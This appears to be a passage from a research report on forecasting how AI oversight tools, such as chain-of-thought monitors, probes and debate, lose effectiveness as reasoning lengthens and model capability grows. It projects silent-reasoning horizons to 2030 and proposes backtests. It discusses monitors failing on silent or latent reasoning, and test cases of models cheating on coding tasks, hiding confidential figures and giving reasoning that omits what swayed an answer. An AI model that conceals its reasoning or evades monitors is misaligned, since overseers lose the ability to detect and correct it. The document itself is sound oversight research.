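Suppose a tool scores about 98% at one step, 96% at two, 92% at four and 86% at eight. The first three shapes can all fit these scores. The last column of the table shows roughly how many cases a researcher would need at each level for an 80% chance of telling the first two apart.

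| Steps | 0.98ⁿ | 0.5 + 0.5·0.96ⁿ | 1/(1 + n/49) | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Curves identical |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 9,900 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1,150 |
| 32 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 150 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 25 |

The first curve falls by 2% of its current score at each step, and the second falls by 4% of its current height above a floor of 0.5. Both start at 1, so each drops by 0.02 in the first step. They stay within about 0.01 of each other up to eight steps, but at 64 steps the first has fallen to 0.27 and the second to 0.54.

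The tool on the second curve is worse, even though it scores higher at 64 steps. At that length, it follows the reasoning in only 0.96⁶⁴, or 7%, of cases and guesses in the rest. The tool on the first curve follows the reasoning in 27% of cases.

Testing longer puzzles is the simplest way to tell the curves apart. At 32 steps, 150 cases separate them better than thousands of cases at eight steps. This comparison applies when the researcher already knows both curves exactly. In practice, the fitted values can shift in ways that make the curves look alike, so a study should test several long puzzle lengths and use more cases.

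A second check is to measure the floor, which is the tool's score on puzzles with the evidence removed. For example, the researcher can show a monitor the reasoning from a different puzzle. If the tool still scores 0.5, a curve that falls to zero can't be right.

Evaluators can also ask the monitor to name the final box as well as its colour. A monitor that guesses the colour correctly will rarely guess the right box too, so the share of fully correct answers at 64 steps would be close to 7% on the second curve and 27% on the first.

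The tool could still fail suddenly at a level nobody has tested. If it has a hard limit at 40 steps, its scores at up to 32 steps may show no sign of it.

Statistical criteria for choosing a curve don't remove the problem. Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2(k − ln L)

where k is the number of values fitted and L is the probability of the observed data under the best fit. A lower AIC is better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. But AIC measures how well a curve fits the levels a researcher has tested. With 1,000 cases at eight steps, the expected difference between the first two curves is only about 0.8, and statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 as too small to settle the choice. It's safer to publish the forecast from every curve that fits about equally well. Here that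 would mean a range of 0.27 to 0.54 at 64 steps.

The table also gives a rough idea of how far a forecast can reach. The three curves are within 0.04 of one another at twice the highest tested level, but up to 0.26 apart at eight times that level.

### Predicting from the capability gap

Engels and colleagues fitted curves to the capability gap instead of to complexity. They had language models play games in which one model oversees another, and gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. If the overseer's rating is G and the overseen model's is H, the chance that oversight succeeds is

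P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower has a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

These ratings apply to one game only. To make predictions about other models, the researchers related them to general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They proposed a curve with three parts:

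- Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game properly, so its rating is flat.
- Between g₁ and g₂, its rating rises in a straight line.
- Above g₂, it already plays as well as possible, so its rating is flat again.

Engels and colleagues checked this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can make the two moves add up to 5. The models wrote programs that played one another. The models' ratings followed the three-part curve, levelling off once models found this strategy. Some weaker models didn't fit the curve well, which Engels and colleagues attribute partly to flaws in the Arena ratings.

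The debate game had three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets. The judge couldn't see the source text. On a dataset about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but not more successful debaters. Two other datasets gave similar results. On the fourth, capability made little difference in either role.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability. The estimate allows for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and assumes the best number of stages.

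The 51.7% figure is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. It is also extrapolated from models that spanned only 274 Arena points, on the assumption that the straight part of each line continues.

The Elo formula's minimum accuracy is also too low for debate. If the judge's rating in the game were 400 points too low, the formula would give 9% accuracy, although the judge could reach 50% by guessing. Rescaling the formula so that its minimum is 50% would fix this.

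The models are now old. The researchers ran most of the tests between February and April 2025, on models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Every pairing also faced questions from the same pool, so the study can't show whether a given gap matters more when the reasoning is longer. A study that varied both could start from

ln(odds of success) = a − s ln n − d × gap

for a tool whose floor is zero. This assumes that complexity does the same damage at every gap. The researcher could test that by leaving out the hardest tasks with the largest gaps, fitting the formula to everything else, and comparing its prediction with the results.

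### Projecting unwritten reasoning to 2030

The no-CoT time horizon is the quantity with the longest record to extrapolate. *Think Fast* put it at about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with a doubling time of 373 days and an interval of 167 to 691 days. If D is the doubling time and t is the number of days since then,

horizon = 3 minutes × 2^(t/D)

| Doubling time | September 2026 | January 2028 | January 2030 |
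|---|---|---|---|
| 167 days | 5 minutes | 39 minutes | 13.6 hours |
| 373 days | 4 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 691 days | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |

Forecasts of the horizon for January 2030 range from 12 minutes to 13.6 hours, a factor of about 70. A CoT monitor would face very different problems at the two ends of this range. A model with the shortest horizon might have to write down most of a complicated plan, while a model with the longest might not.

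The range widens further if the starting point is also uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.5 ran from under a minute to about an hour. Starting at 1 minute with the slowest growth gives 4 minutes in 2030, and starting at 1 hour with the fastest gives 271 hours. Either figure requires both errors to be extreme in the same direction, so these are outer limits rather than likely outcomes.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already allows a test of these predictions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* cites the median forecast in *Think Fast*, which was that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028. This is a little below the 9.5 minutes in the table, probably because the fitted trend line passes below GPT-5.5. Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and even the lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 5 minutes that the fastest growth rate gives for Astra's release date.

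The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump using only maths problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the institute's figures as 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. That increase is 3.1 doublings, which would take more than three years at the central rate.

The range of 15 to 40 minutes is uncertain because it rests partly on imaginary benchmarks and the institute had little time for testing. The institute also notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training (contamination), which could have inflated its estimate. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* reports this caveat but argues that general progress would have put Astra at only 5 to 9 minutes, so something else must have changed.

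Restarting the projection from Astra, at 30 minutes in September 2026, gives 1.7, 4.8 and 78 hours by January 2030 for the same three doubling times. Adding Astra raises the central forecast from 37 minutes to 4.8 hours. One model isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper or made a single jump, and the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

### Arguments about extrapolation

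The main argument for extending a curve is that many trends in AI have been regular. No-CoT horizons, for example, rose fairly steadily from 2019 to early 2026 across 14 models with different designs and training. A quirk of one model is unlikely to explain a trend that holds across that many.

Some patterns in oversight have also carried over to new models. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability tends to rise with the length of the chain of thought, and OpenAI saw the same tendency when it ran their tests on Astra.

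A developer who relies on last year's test results instead of extrapolating is in effect forecasting that nothing has changed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that risk assessments include projections of the properties oversight depends on, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".

A first objection is that much of the evidence comes from small models. The probes that failed at counting cities were used on models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may be easier to probe. A curve fitted to small models could therefore underestimate how well probes work on frontier models. It could also overestimate how well CoT monitors work there, because a small model has to write down steps that a large one can do silently.

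That second problem affects any curve for a CoT monitor. Suppose the chance of detecting a clue depends on how the number of steps needed to decode it, n, compares with the number the model can do silently, h:

P = (n/h)² / (1 + (n/h)²)

If the model can do two steps silently, the monitor detects an eight-step clue 94% of the time. If the next model can do eight steps silently, the monitor detects the same clue 50% of the time. A curve fitted to the first model would still predict 94%, because neither the task nor the monitor has changed.

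Astra's results on questions that chain facts together suggest that h can change quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought*, Subramani selected problems on which GPT-5.6 Sol did badly, and Astra did well on some of them, moderately on others and badly on the rest. A researcher could allow for such changes by measuring h for each model and plotting the monitor's score against n/h. If the curves for several models coincide, the researcher can forecast the monitor's score for a new model by measuring only that model's h. If they don't, something besides silent ability is affecting the score. That seems quite possible, since Dhoot and Hao found that models often write out calculations they could have done silently.

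New architectures, such as looped models, could make the old axis meaningless. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives developers a strong reason to use them. Some experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra's own loops than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that models' reasoning could become less visible, or not visible at all if models stop using written reasoning.

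The experts interviewed for the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 report on oversight disagreed about whether latent reasoning architectures, which let a model reason entirely in its internal state, will take over. If these replace reasoning in text, CoT monitors will have nothing to read, and a degradation curve for them will no longer apply, however well it fitted earlier models. Otherwise, the curve may stay useful for years. Past scores can't settle which will happen, because that depends on what developers choose to build. A forecast for a CoT monitor should therefore state that it applies only to models that reason in text, and give the chance of a change in architecture separately.

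Training can also change what models write without any change in architecture. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models became worse at controlling their chains of thought as they went through more post-training, the stage that follows initial training on text. The tests asked models to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In Astra, control instead increased during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

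Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. A researcher who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI is still investigating the cause of the increase. It is fairly confident that it didn't train Astra directly on how its reasoning looked, and quite confident that changes in architecture weren't responsible.

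### What carried over to Astra

OpenAI's tests of Astra also show that one model's curve can roughly predict the shape of another's while overestimating its height. Astra's longer reasoning was still easier to monitor, but Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, so Sol's curve would have predicted scores that were too high at those lengths.

A curve plotted against chain length would have transferred better than one plotted against the reasoning effort setting, because the same setting can produce different amounts of reasoning in different models. When both models ran at medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment, largely because it wrote much less. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, most of the gap closed in three environments, including one that tests whether a model cheats on impossible coding tasks.

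Matching for length didn't help in every test. Astra remained harder to monitor in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient's opinion could sway its answer to a health question. There, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning seemed to justify them without relying on that information. This resembles the thyroid cases, where a patient's sex influenced the diagnosis without appearing as a reason.

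A monitor that saw only actions and final answers scored higher, partly because the answers were more open about what had influenced them. But in one sabotage test, the monitor scored higher on Astra than on Sol because Astra hid confidential figures less skilfully. Each tool needs its own forecast, and a rising score doesn't always mean that a model has become more open.

### Testing forecasts on past models

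A backtest shows how well a forecasting method would have worked if researchers had used it earlier. For an oversight tool, it could go as follows:

1. Put the models in order of release and choose a cut-off date.
2. Fit several curve shapes to the older models' scores, using only tasks, thresholds and filters that were available at the time.
3. Write down a prediction and an interval for each newer model at every level of complexity.
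4. Run the tool on the newer models and record the errors.
5. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

The method should beat a simple rule, such as predicting that the next model will score the same as the last one. If the curve misses by 8 points on average and the simple rule misses by 6, the curve adds nothing. The method's 90% intervals should also contain the result about nine times in ten. If they do so only half the time, the method is overconfident.

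No one seems to have published a backtest that does all this for an oversight tool, but researchers have run similar tests on forecasts of model capabilities.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested six forecasting methods on models divided into four groups. It fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The best method used a model's release date to predict a general score summarising several benchmarks, then used that score to predict the result on one benchmark. For frontier models, its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones, was 0.082, or about 8 percentage points if scores run from 0 to 1. Predicting directly from the release date gave an error of 0.125. The worst method, which used training compute to predict an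 Elo rating and then used that rating to predict the benchmark result, gave 0.197.

These results are encouraging for the approach of Engels and colleagues, which also uses general ability as an intermediate step. However, each group had few frontier models, so the errors are noisy. The 0.082 is also the lowest of six results, so a researcher who had to choose a method in advance might have done worse.

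Predictions for a new model improve a lot when a few of its scores are already known. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from those of older models, plus one, five or ten scores from the new model itself. For DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 12.0 points with one known score, 7.2 with five and 3.7 with ten. For GPT-4.1, it was 7.3, 3.3 and 2.4. For an oversight tool, this suggests testing each new model at two or three levels and using the older models' curves to estimate the rest. If a researcher had done this with Astra, the first few scores would have shown that Sol's curve was too high.

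A forecast's reliability also depends on how far the target is from the models used in the fit. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less computing power to predict how often a target model would solve a set of problems. The forecasts were useful only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's computing power. Without them, the errors grew and the fitted values became unreliable. This result comes from one family of forecasts and may not apply to probes. If it does, models with 2 to 9 billion parameters are probably too small to support a forecast for frontier models.

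A backtest can also look good because it covers a period when the trend was steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general ability began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A straight line fitted before then would have predicted only about half the gains that followed, and any backtest that ended in early 2024 would have missed this error.

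Researchers can find such changes by fitting a separate curve to each period and comparing the curves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does this with benchmark scores and training compute, using models from four periods up to March 2025. The same approach would work for a monitor's scores on the box puzzle. If the curve shifts between periods by more than its error bars allow, the forecast interval should be at least wide enough to cover another shift of that size.

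Open-weight models are the most practical choice for a first backtest of an oversight tool, because researchers can still run the old versions, read their full reasoning and train probes on their activations. Astra is a less suitable target now that its results are public, since a researcher could keep adjusting the method until it predicted them. A fairer test would be to publish the curves and intervals before the next model comes out, then run the same tasks on that model without changing the tool.
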